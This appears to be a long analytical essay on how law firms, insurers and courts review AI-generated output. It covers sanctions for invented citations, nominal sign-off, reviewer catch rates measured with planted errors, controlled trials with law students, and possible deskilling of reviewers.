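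The firm also had a policy that prohibited AI use without approval until 12 March 2025 and, from that day, required lawyers to review AI output meticulously. The firm filed the motion five days later. Lead counsel said that because of the ban, he had no reason to suspect an invented case.

Opposing counsel reported *Mack* in May. In July lead counsel told the judge three times that the problem was a single case. Opposing counsel then checked the rest of the motion and listed 14 places where it cited cases for things they did not hold. The firm attributed only two of the false citations in its filings to AI and did not explain the others, so AI may not have caused all of them.

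The drafter escaped sanctions because the Illinois rule applies only to the person who signs. Lead counsel argued that nobody could expect him to read every case his partners had cited. But he had repeatedly lost the argument about other sources of lead at trial, and a newly found case decided it in his favour, so Judge Thomas Cushing held that reasonable inquiry included reading at least that case. The judge also advised firms to have documents signed by the lawyer who did the work or actively supervised it.

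A drafting tool could help a partner apply this standard by listing the authorities that are new to the case and marking those that support its central argument. She might then need to read only five decisions herself instead of 58. Somebody else would still have to read the others, and nobody at the Chicago firm was clearly responsible for that.

### A policy that a partner ignored

In a Mississippi dispute over legal fees, both sides submitted filings that cited invented cases. On each side, an out-of-state lawyer used AI without verifying the output, and the filing carried the signature of a local lawyer who hadn't reviewed it. One of the local lawyers had earlier let his colleague add his signature to documents he hadn't read.

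In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), the city's lead lawyer was a partner in a Texas firm that required its lawyers to independently verify the output of its AI research software. According to the order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, she knew the policy and ignored it. She also told the court that the software covered the places where her firm usually worked, which did not include Mississippi, and then contradicted herself when the judge expressed concern.

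The firm had a policy, but its lawyers could apparently file without following it. A second lawyer's signature didn't help either, because he relied on the first.

The Texas lawyer argued that her statements of the law were correct even though the cases were invented. Judge Sharion Aycock gave her no credit for this and quoted an earlier ruling that called such an outcome "a stroke of pure luck". A reviewer who judges a draft by whether its conclusions sound right will accept an invented case when it supports a correct statement of the law.

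| Case | Sanctions on the lawyers | Effect on the client |
|---|---|---|
| Flycatcher | $38,877.59 in fees and costs | Lost by default judgment |
| Jordan | $49,500 for the firm and $10,000 for lead counsel | Lost two arguments against the verdict, including that the damages were excessive |
| Withers | Fines of $3,500 and $2,500 for the AI users, who may not appear in that court for two years, and $1,000 for each local lawyer | Both sides lost their lawyers and their trial date |

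The local lawyers in Withers had acted carelessly, not in bad faith, but carelessness was enough for Rule 11 sanctions in that court. Failla had to find bad faith because she was acting on her own initiative. She based that finding partly on the lawyer's conscious avoidance, meaning he knew his citations were probably false and chose not to find out.

Sanctions don't reliably change behaviour. The plaintiff's lead lawyer in Withers apologised at a hearing in January 2026, then filed more nonexistent authorities in a bankruptcy court in March. Earlier orders had "not stemmed the tide", according to Cushing.

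Review can also fail when the document changes after it has been checked. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose law clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them.

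### Why the hallucination count is not an error rate

The best-known list of such cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It mainly collects decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations. It had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American, according to the company Vaquill (2026). Williams gives an undated total of over 2,293, so the figure may depend on the date and on whether Charlotin had revised the list.

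The list can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings were prepared with AI, and the list includes only some of those with invented material. It includes a case only if somebody noticed the problem, the court wrote about it, and Charlotin or a contributor found the decision. UNC Law Library compared his American total of 1,058 in early June 2026 with the number of decisions that legal databases had marked with a warning about such material. Lexis had 889, and Westlaw had 797.

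The number of cases can also rise while the error rate falls. Suppose lawyers and litigants prepare 10,000 filings with AI one year and 200,000 the next, and the number with invented cases rises from 100 to 800. That is eight times as many, but the rate has dropped from 1% to 0.4%. These figures are hypothetical, but growth on that scale is plausible. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal complaints in which the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-written rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. The Straits Times reports that hallucinations in Charlotin's data rose roughly eightfold within a year.

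The list is also weak evidence about licensed professionals as a group, because about 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves, who had no lawyer to review anything. It over-represents errors that are easy to prove. Anyone can search for a case and find that it doesn't exist, but opposing counsel in Jordan spent 59.5 hours uncovering the false citations and the other errors. A brief that leaves out a controlling decision would usually not qualify for the list, because it contains nothing invented.

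### Denials in 1.2 seconds

Medicine has a similar problem when insurers decide whether to pay for care. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes PxDx, a system used by the American health insurer Cigna. Software flagged claims for procedures that Cigna did not accept for the listed diagnosis, and company doctors signed off on the denials in batches. Internal documents reportedly showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

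At 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute each. A person reading 250 words a minute gets through five words in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors can't have read the patients' records.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It says PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, and speeds up payment for routine procedures. It also says nobody goes without care, because the review takes place after treatment. This reply is partly persuasive, because a rule about matching codes doesn't need a doctor to apply it. But in that case the doctor's sign-off adds only the appearance of a medical judgement, and the patient may still have to pay the bill.

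Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, arguing in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* that their insurance plans promised them a decision by a medical director. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead. The judge assumed the patients' allegations were true in order to decide whether they had a valid legal claim, and didn't rule on the allegations themselves.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, regulates how insurers use AI, algorithms and other software tools in deciding whether care is medically necessary. An insurer therefore gains little by saying its system isn't AI. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do that, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

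The law sets no minimum time per case. A physician who clicks "deny" after 1.2 seconds hasn't considered the patient's history, but a 40-second review is harder to judge. A regulator would need to know whether the physician opened the record and what she looked at.

### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Companies could try to avoid the restriction by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

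The EU Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and a lender refused the loan. The applicant wanted to know how SCHUFA had reached the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant could be left without protection, because the agency would deny having decided anything and the lender usually couldn't explain how the agency produced the score. The court didn't define how strong the reliance must be. The German court that referred the case said a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

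The ruling concerns decisions about individuals that use their personal data, so a memo on a bakery's contract falls outside it. A European legal aid office could be affected if it bought scores predicting which applicants had a winnable case and its staff turned away nearly everyone with a low score. Adding an approval button probably wouldn't help, since European data protection authorities say in their guidance that human involvement must be more than token. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Such an office should find out how often its staff depart from the score, and why.

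### How records change the reviewer's judgement

Records help a regulator or employer find out later what a reviewer did. They can also change her decision at the time, because she knows somebody may read them.

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. The radiologists worked without AI the first time, and the other three times they saw results they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of these results wrong, with eight false alarms and four missed findings, and told the radiologists either that the AI results would be kept on file or that they would be deleted.

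| Condition | Radiologist wrong when the AI raised a false alarm | Radiologist wrong when the AI missed a finding |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI results kept | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| AI results deleted | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI results kept, suspicious area outlined | 80.5% | 20.7% |

The first row gives the radiologists' own error rates on the same images. Most of the increase in errors came from seeing a wrong AI result, whether or not the radiologists believed it would stay on file. Believing that it would made them somewhat more likely to accept false alarms. The difference for missed findings was in the same direction, but it is based on only four images. This was a pilot study with six radiologists, so the direction of the effects is more useful than their size.

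Radiologists may have good reason to worry about a record of the AI's findings. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient if the AI had found the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. In the cancer case, the figures were about 79% and 64%. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong weakened the effect.

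These participants read short written cases without hearing witnesses or deliberating, so real verdicts could differ. Nobody seems to have run either experiment with lawyers. Still, a lawyer who dismisses a tool's warning about a deadline can imagine a former client's lawyer reading that warning aloud in court. If she accepts a false warning, the result is usually no worse than an unnecessary filing.

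A firm could remove this pressure by deleting the tool's output, but it could not then investigate a mistake. It would do better to keep the output and let the reviewer record why she disagreed, for example "Deadline runs from service on 4 May, not from filing." The record should also include how often such warnings proved wrong in testing. But if she has to give a reason only when she rejects the output, accepting it becomes easier. Asking her to point to the relevant sentence in either case avoids this.

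### Signs of nominal review

Nominal review is recorded as done but could not have caught the errors it was meant to catch. An employer or regulator can often recognise it without redoing the work.

The time spent per item is the simplest sign of review in name only. A manager can estimate the shortest time the check could take and compare it with the logged time. If finding and reading a paragraph takes at least 30 seconds, a reviewer who logs 60 approvals in four minutes can't have checked them all in that time. A long logged time doesn't prove that anybody was reading, because the window may just have been left open. Short times can also mislead when a lawyer has read the decision on paper.

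Near-total acceptance is suspicious if the tool is wrong much more often than the reviewer rejects its findings. Suppose tests show that 10% of a tool's findings are wrong, and a lawyer reviews 400 findings and rejects four. About 40 were probably wrong, so even if all four rejections were correct, she accepted roughly 36 wrong findings. A reviewer who rejects *r* of *N* findings from a tool with error rate *e* can be expected to have accepted at least *eN* − *r* wrong ones. If the tool were wrong only 1% of the time, four rejections would be about right. A high acceptance rate means little until the firm has tested the tool on similar work.

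The clearest sign of review in name only may be that nobody can name the person who checked a particular claim. At least four partners in the Chicago firm had some part in the motion, but nobody had read *Mack v. Anderson* before the motion was filed.

The filing system can hold smaller clues that a review may have been in name only. An approval may be older than the final version of the document, or an assistant may be adding signatures from a template. A manager who sees several approvals in the last minutes before a deadline should check a few of them, though some lawyers review documents earlier and record their approvals at the end.

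### Building sign-off around single claims

A designer can make it hard to sign a document without any review by attaching approval to each claim. For a court brief in the bakery's dispute with its flour supplier, the record might look like this:

| Claim | Source | Checked by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract required notice within seven days | Clause 20 | Associate | Accepted |
| The supplier gave notice after twelve days | Supplier's letter | Associate | Accepted |
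| The flood lasted three weeks | News report | Associate | Changed to "about two weeks" |
| Courts in the state enforce such deadlines strictly | Appellate decision | Nobody yet | Open |

The partner who signs the brief can see that nobody has read the appellate decision, the source her argument most depends on. She can read it herself or assign it, without repeating the associate's work on the other three. This division of labour answers the reasonable part of lead counsel's complaint in Jordan, that one person can't read everything. It works only if the person named in the third column opened the source. A claim whose entry reads "AI citation check passed" should still be treated as unreviewed.

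The software can also prevent the brief from being prepared for filing while a row is open. Claude for Legal has similar gates before some actions. A gate here would have helped in Withers, where the filing could go ahead even if nobody followed the policy. Two more rules follow from the other failures. A change to a claim should cancel its approval, which would have sent the second version of the Louisiana brief back for review. Nobody should be able to add another lawyer's signature from a template, and each signer should have to approve the final version herself.

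The log behind this table should record which version of the tool produced each claim, which source the checker opened and what she changed. Ordinary software should write the log, not a language model, as with the list of the tool's searches. A firm should decide in advance who may read the log, because lawyers who expect their managers to rank them by speed will work faster, and an opposing party may try to obtain the log in a later lawsuit.

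Approving each item separately takes time, so one approval can reasonably cover a group of routine, low-stakes facts, such as the parties' addresses. But batch approval of medical claim refusals or court citations saves time by skipping the review that was supposed to happen.

### When gates become clicks

A sceptic would say that none of these measures works for long, because people click through required review steps without doing the review. Cigna's doctors signed off on denials, reportedly in batches that averaged about a second per claim. A tired associate can click "accepted" 60 times without opening a document, leaving the firm with a detailed log of a review that never happened. The firm may be worse off than if it had no log, because the partner now trusts the log.

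This objection is largely right about gates that require only a yes, such as "Have you verified all citations?" A lawyer who believes her citations are fine will answer yes in good faith. A better gate requires something she can get only from the source. For the claim about strict deadlines, the tool could open the decision and prompt her to select the sentence that supports it. If she can't find one, she has discovered a problem. She could still select a sentence at random or have another AI tool choose one, but she would be evading the check deliberately.

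Designers can also use fewer gates, because a lawyer who faces one before every minor edit may start to ignore them, as she might ignore a constant warning. Gates are best suited to acts that nobody can undo, such as filing, sending and refusing payment.

Gates can also serve the people who install them more than the people they are meant to protect. The court in Withers treated the partner's disregard of her firm's policy as evidence of bad faith, and a lawyer who clicks through a gate has probably made the case against herself easier to prove. A firm could therefore use gates mainly to shift blame onto its associates. One sign of this is how little time it gives them. An associate who receives a brief with 60 citations twenty minutes before the deadline has 20 seconds for each, which is too short for a review, whatever form the approval takes. The software has both numbers when the partner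 assigns the work, so it could warn him while he can still ask the court for more time or cut some of the citations.

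## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

A complete log can show that a lawyer opened every source and approved every claim, but not how many mistakes she missed. To count those, her firm has to know which findings were wrong and compare them with the ones she rejected.

### The two rates that matter

The firm needs to know how often its reviewers accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output (their catch rate). It needs both figures because a reviewer could score perfectly on the first by accepting everything, or on the second by rejecting everything.

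Suppose Ruth and Tom each receive the same 200 findings from a contract-review tool, and 20 are wrong. Ruth catches 12 of the 20 and rejects 9 of the 180 correct ones. Tom approves all 200 without reading them.

| Measure | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Findings accepted | 179 of 200 (89.5%) | 200 of 200 (100%) |
| Right findings accepted | 171 of 180 (95%) | 180 of 180 (100%) |
| Wrong findings caught | 12 of 20 (60%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
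| Wrong findings among those accepted | 8 of 179 (4.5%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Correct decisions | 183 of 200 (91.5%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |

Tom has a higher acceptance rate, which some organisations treat as a sign of success. Williams reports that a guide for legal aid groups in New York tells them to track the percentage of outputs that reviewers accept the first time. He points out that a high percentage may reflect a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer.

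The tool's accuracy doesn't distinguish Ruth from Tom either, because it is 90% for both. Tom might also be more satisfied, since the tool saved him more time. Legal Futures' *GenAI helps lawyers overcome ‘blank page syndrome’* reports on trials at Ashurst, a large London law firm, in which 77% of the lawyers surveyed agreed that AI helped them produce a first draft faster. That result helps a firm predict whether its lawyers will use the product, but it doesn't show whether they check the drafts, since skipping the checks also saves time. In Biro and colleagues' study, the physicians who missed errors mostly trusted the AI drafts.

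Even the share of correct decisions can mislead. Let *e* be the tool's error rate, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* the share of right findings she rejects. She makes more correct decisions than someone who accepts everything only if *e* × *c* is larger than (1 − *e*) × *f*. At Ruth's rates, the tool would have to be wrong more than about 7.7% of the time. If it were wrong only 5% of the time, Ruth would make about 187 correct decisions and Tom would make 190, even though she would catch six errors and he would catch none. Ruth's false rejections would create some extra work, but a single error that Tom missed could lose a client the case.

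The share of accepted findings that are wrong is *e*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]. A firm can use this formula to estimate how often the findings its clients receive are wrong. If the tool's error rate fell from 10% to 5% and Ruth's own rates stayed the same, her share would fall from 4.5% to 2.2%.

The firm should count an error as caught only if it is gone from the final version. If a lawyer edits a paragraph but leaves an invented case in it, the firm should count that error as missed.

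### How to plant known errors

In everyday work, nobody knows which findings are wrong. A senior lawyer could redo a random sample of reviewed findings, and this is the best way to measure the tool's own error rate. It is a slow way to measure reviewers, though. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, she would have to redo about 800 findings to come across 40 errors. It is usually quicker to plant errors and see who finds them:

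1. List the errors that would harm clients most, and plant those.
2. Include omissions as well as mistakes in the text.
3. Hide the planted errors among real findings.
4. Put the right text back before anything leaves the office.
5. Report the catch rate separately for each type of error.

*Who Checks the Citations?* tested AI checkers by planting five types of error in court briefs, and a firm can adapt its methods to test human reviewers. All five types concern citations that are present in the text, so the last row of this table is an addition to the paper's list.

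| Type of error | How to plant it |
|---|---|
| Invented case | Change the volume or page number so that the citation leads nowhere |
| Wrong case name | Attach another real case's name to the citation |
| Wrong page reference | Move the reference a few pages from the passage |
| Misquotation | Change a word or two inside the quotation marks |
| Misstated holding | Alter what the court decided |
| Missing authority | Delete a controlling decision and every mention of it, then adjust the conclusion |

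The study's misquotations replaced words with near-synonyms, such as "resides" for "falls". Detecting these substitutions is a strict test for software, but such errors would rarely matter to a client. A firm would learn more by changing "may" to "must" in a quotation that the argument depends on.

Misstated holdings were the hardest errors to plant convincingly, so the researchers added 300 statements of holdings written by language models, checked each by hand, and found that only 42 were right. A firm can similarly save the errors its own tool makes and plant them in other work. These will look more natural than errors a partner makes up, but the collection will leave out any errors that nobody noticed.

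The firm has to decide in advance what counts as catching an omission. Naming the missing court decision should count, and so should reporting that the search left out the courts where it would have appeared. Writing "more research may be needed" shouldn't count, because a reviewer could write that on every memo.

If a planted citation appears three times in a brief, all three have to match, or the reviewer may notice the inconsistency without checking the source. Planted errors also need to be infrequent. The researchers put errors in half of their brief excerpts, which suits a test of software but would soon make a lawyer suspicious. If a firm plants one error in every 25 findings, it needs 1,000 findings to collect 40 results. Five lawyers who each review 50 findings a week would review that many in four weeks.

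Reviewers will also reject some findings that the firm thought were right. Someone should check those findings before counting the rejections as false. The AI systems in *Who Checks the Citations?* found more than ten citation mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, all filed before 2022.

If a reviewer misses a planted citation and then writes a paragraph that relies on it, restoring the original citation won't fix her paragraph. The software should reveal the planted error as soon as she approves the finding, before she can use it elsewhere. It should also prevent anyone from sending or filing the document until someone who didn't plant the errors confirms that all of them are gone. A drawback of revealing errors immediately is that a lawyer who learns she missed one will probably check more carefully for a while, so her later results will look better than her ordinary work.

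### How sure a firm can be of the result

If reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted errors, the catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 86%. The firm can conclude that its reviewers miss many errors, but not that another office with a catch rate of 80% is better at catching them.

The overall figure can also hide the most serious weakness. Suppose the firm planted ten errors of each of four types.

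| Planted error | Caught | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| Misquotation | 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| Misstated holding | 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| Missing controlling decision | 4 of 10 | 17% to 69% |
| All types | 30 of 40 | 60% to 86% |

These results are invented, but AI checkers have shown gaps of this size. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 found 95.2% of misquotations but only 52.8% of wrong page references.

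With ten errors per type, the firm can't tell whether its lawyers overlook a third or four fifths of the missing decisions. It can still act on the result, perhaps by adding a list of the tool's searches to each memo and testing again. To estimate a catch rate of 75% to within five percentage points, it would need nearly 300 planted errors. It would need more if a few reviewers did most of the reviewing, because results from the same reviewer tend to be similar.

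### Testing colleagues on live work

A lawyer may reasonably resent learning that her employer has been slipping false cases into her work. Her clients could also object if they paid for the hour she spent on an error her firm planted.

The firm can avoid most of these problems by using copies of closed matters, where no client is waiting and nothing can be filed by mistake. But people who know they are being tested probably look harder than they would when tired at the end of the week, so the result is likely to overstate how many errors they usually catch. Planting errors in live work gives a more realistic result but is riskier.

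A fair compromise is to tell everyone that planted errors will appear over the next few months, without saying when or where, and to agree first on who will see the results. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is a partial precedent. The researchers measured how well 13 Norwegian doctors examined patients' bowels during routine care. The doctors consented to the use of their results, and a regional ethics committee approved the study. But the study involved only ordinary work, and deliberately adding errors calls for more safeguards.

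Reporting results only for the whole team is kinder and more accurate than scoring each lawyer. If eight lawyers share 40 planted errors equally, each gets five, and the difference between catching three and catching five can easily be luck. Individual scores would therefore be mostly meaningless, though tempting to use in appraisals. Lawyers who fear a ranking will also have a reason to warn each other about the planted errors.

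If a firm plants errors in a copy of a court filing to test a lawyer's review, nothing should be filed until someone has removed the errors from the copy and the lawyer has gone back to the clean original. If a case the firm invented reached a judge, the firm couldn't blame the AI, because it would have written the citation itself, knowing it was false.

### When procedure replaces evidence

Few firms publish rates like these. Williams, who works for the New York courts, found that the state's legal institutions still ask for them. Legal educators tell lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known error rate. A state bar report tells legal aid groups to establish their own error rates, and quotes experts who want courts to find or conduct independent tests. The bar association's ethics guidelines acknowledge that independent studies and benchmarks are not available.

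Williams says these requests come from bar reports and training material. The courts' model rule calls for careful review and an understanding of a tool's capabilities and limitations. Lawyers can hardly gain that understanding without evidence about the tool, but the rule does not require an error rate.

Williams argues that institutions have filled the gap with written policies, mandatory training, checklists and small private pilots. The bar's ethics committee questioned whether lawyers can supervise tools they don't understand, then told them to vet the tools for reliability. One New York judge improvised reliability tests while deciding a dispute. Williams objects that such procedures are easy to audit and create an "illusion of diligence" without anyone learning whether they work.

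He borrows three questions from engineering risk analysis: how often a failure happens, how severe it is, and how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm. The answers can change which errors a firm worries about. Suppose a tool writes 1,000 memos. It invents a case in 40 of them, and reviewers catch 95% of those, so two get through. It omits a controlling decision in 10, but reviewers catch only 40% of those, so six get through. If the two errors are equally severe, the omissions do more damage, even though a vendor's table of error rates would make invented cases look four times as important.

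Williams has good grounds for saying that existing studies are too few and too different to tell a lawyer how a tool will fail on her task, but some of his other conclusions go too far. He writes that statistical methods "do not apply" to generated documents because each document is unique. Yet he also asks for failure rates by task, which are statistics about generated documents. Although a single memo has no error rate, we can calculate one for the citations in 200 memos. *Who Checks the Citations?* measured such a rate by having eight versions of ChatGPT write legal documents and checking more than 8,000 citations.

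His argument is stronger for omissions, since nobody can list everything a memo might have included. Planting omissions partly solves this problem. The firm knows it removed ten controlling decisions, so it can count how many of those removals its lawyers failed to notice, though this doesn't show how often the tool leaves out a controlling decision on its own.

Williams also dismisses local tests, and he is right that they are small, private and hard to compare. But a shared benchmark of AI tools can't measure whether a firm's own lawyers catch the errors, and Williams himself wants software that would let organisations run standard tests on their own documents. He is most persuasive about legal aid offices and people without lawyers, who can't be expected to plant errors and calculate intervals. A court system or bar association would have to run the tests for them and publish the results.

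Checklists and logs may well help reviewers catch errors, even without evidence that they do. A firm can test a checklist by giving it to half its reviewers and comparing the share of errors each group catches.

Williams reports that courts have accepted measured error rates for technology-assisted review for more than a decade, based on tests on samples that people had checked. Computing researchers developed the methods and software, and lawyers contributed their knowledge of what mattered.

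### A controlled trial with law students

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two AI tools for legal work in a trial reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. Vincent AI, from the legal research company vLex, retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them. OpenAI's o1-preview is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, and it was not connected to a legal database.

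The trial covered six realistic assignments, such as writing a legal memo, analysing a complaint and drafting a non-disclosure agreement. Each student did two assignments with Vincent, two with o1-preview and two without AI, randomly assigned, according to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan law school's magazine. The researchers graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports the working paper's results for 127 students.

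| Result | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in quality, on four of the six assignments | 8% to 15% | 10% to 28% |
| Reduction in time, on five of the six | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% |
| Hallucinations in the completed work | 3 | 11 |

The tools mainly improved clarity, organisation and professionalism. Evidence on accuracy was mixed, although o1-preview improved it when students had to analyse a single document. Neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement. According to the published article, Vincent did not increase hallucinations, which suggests that access to legal sources helped.

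The hallucinations left in the students' finished work are the trial's closest measure of review, but calculating a catch rate would also require knowing how many the students removed. For example, 11 invented cases would remain if a tool produced 12 and students deleted one, or if it produced 100 and they deleted 89.

A trial with students can show whether a tool changes the speed and quality of work by people with some legal training. Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences in the students' ability explain the result. But the trial can't show how many errors a practising lawyer would catch. Her greater knowledge should help her notice a missing decision, but she also has a deadline, other clients and perhaps a habit of trusting drafts from junior colleagues, which could make her miss more. We therefore can't safely adjust the students' results to estimate hers.

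The trial was reasonably independent. Two law firms and the two universities paid for it, while OpenAI and vLex provided free access to their tools but no money.

More recent legal trials have also relied on students. They include Worledge and colleagues' test of a court tool and a study described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, in which students used AI to revise their own memos. Ashurst tested practising lawyers, and Legal Futures reports that they struggled to tell legally correct case studies written by AI from those written by people. This shows how convincing the AI's correct work was, but not how often lawyers would spot incorrect work, so planting errors is worthwhile.

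### Measuring again when the model changes

A catch rate describes particular reviewers checking a particular tool at a particular time. Results from one generation of models may not hold for the next, and the change isn't always an improvement.

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reported an earlier randomised trial in which GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. A firm that relied on that result would have underestimated how much o1-preview could improve quality.

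*Who Checks the Citations?* found that a newer model hallucinated more citations than an older one. It counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or had the wrong name. Early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations, and the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, hallucinated 1.23%. GPT-5.1, released later, hallucinated 6.57%.

The newer models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less famous. A litigator may recognise a landmark case that GPT-3.5 has misdescribed, but she is less likely to know an obscure one. Her catch rate could therefore fall after an upgrade even if she worked just as carefully.

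A firm should repeat its tests whenever the vendor changes the model or the lawyers start using it for a new kind of work. Williams adds that the law also changes, so an unchanged tool can start giving outdated answers when a court overrules a case.

Small tests reliably detect only large changes. If the catch rate really dropped from 75% to 60%, the firm would need about 150 planted errors per round for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. With 40 per round, the firm should treat a fall from 30 catches to 24 as a reason to collect more results.

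When more errors start getting through, the cause may be the tool or the reviewers. Testing reviewers with planted errors of the same kinds and difficulty as before will show whether they are catching fewer, and rechecking a random sample of real output will show whether the tool's error rate has changed.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Reviewers may also lose skill because the tool does work that used to keep them in practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer.

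In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths. They looked only at examinations done without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

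This observational study compared two periods without random assignment, so the patients, season or workload may have differed between them. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) pointed out that the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, nearly doubled after AI was introduced, from 795 to 1,382. The heavier workload alone could have left doctors tired or hurried and led them to miss more. Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce detection, as quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills*.

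Pedersen and colleagues found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the endoscopists found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

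Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. But some inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and the results don't rule out a modest decline in performance.

The two studies also addressed different questions. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. If they are right, that should give little reassurance to a law firm that has no plans to stop using its tool, because its lawyers are in the same position as the Polish doctors.

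In the study described by Minnesota Law, by contrast, students who had used AI to draw together legal materials did better on a later analysis without AI than students who hadn't, perhaps because they started it with a better understanding of the law. But the study covered only one short sequence of tasks, so it provides little evidence about the effects of two years of daily use.

These studies looked at doctors searching the bowel for growths, which differs from reviewing a memo, and didn't test whether the doctors caught the AI's mistakes. They are most relevant to omissions, because a lawyer notices that a memo omits a court decision by using the knowledge and research habits she would need to write the memo herself. If she loses those, she may catch invented cases as often as before but fewer omitted ones.

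A firm can track its lawyers' research skills by asking them to research a question without AI every few months and having a senior colleague grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. The firm should run the first round before it introduces the AI tool, so that it has a baseline for later results.
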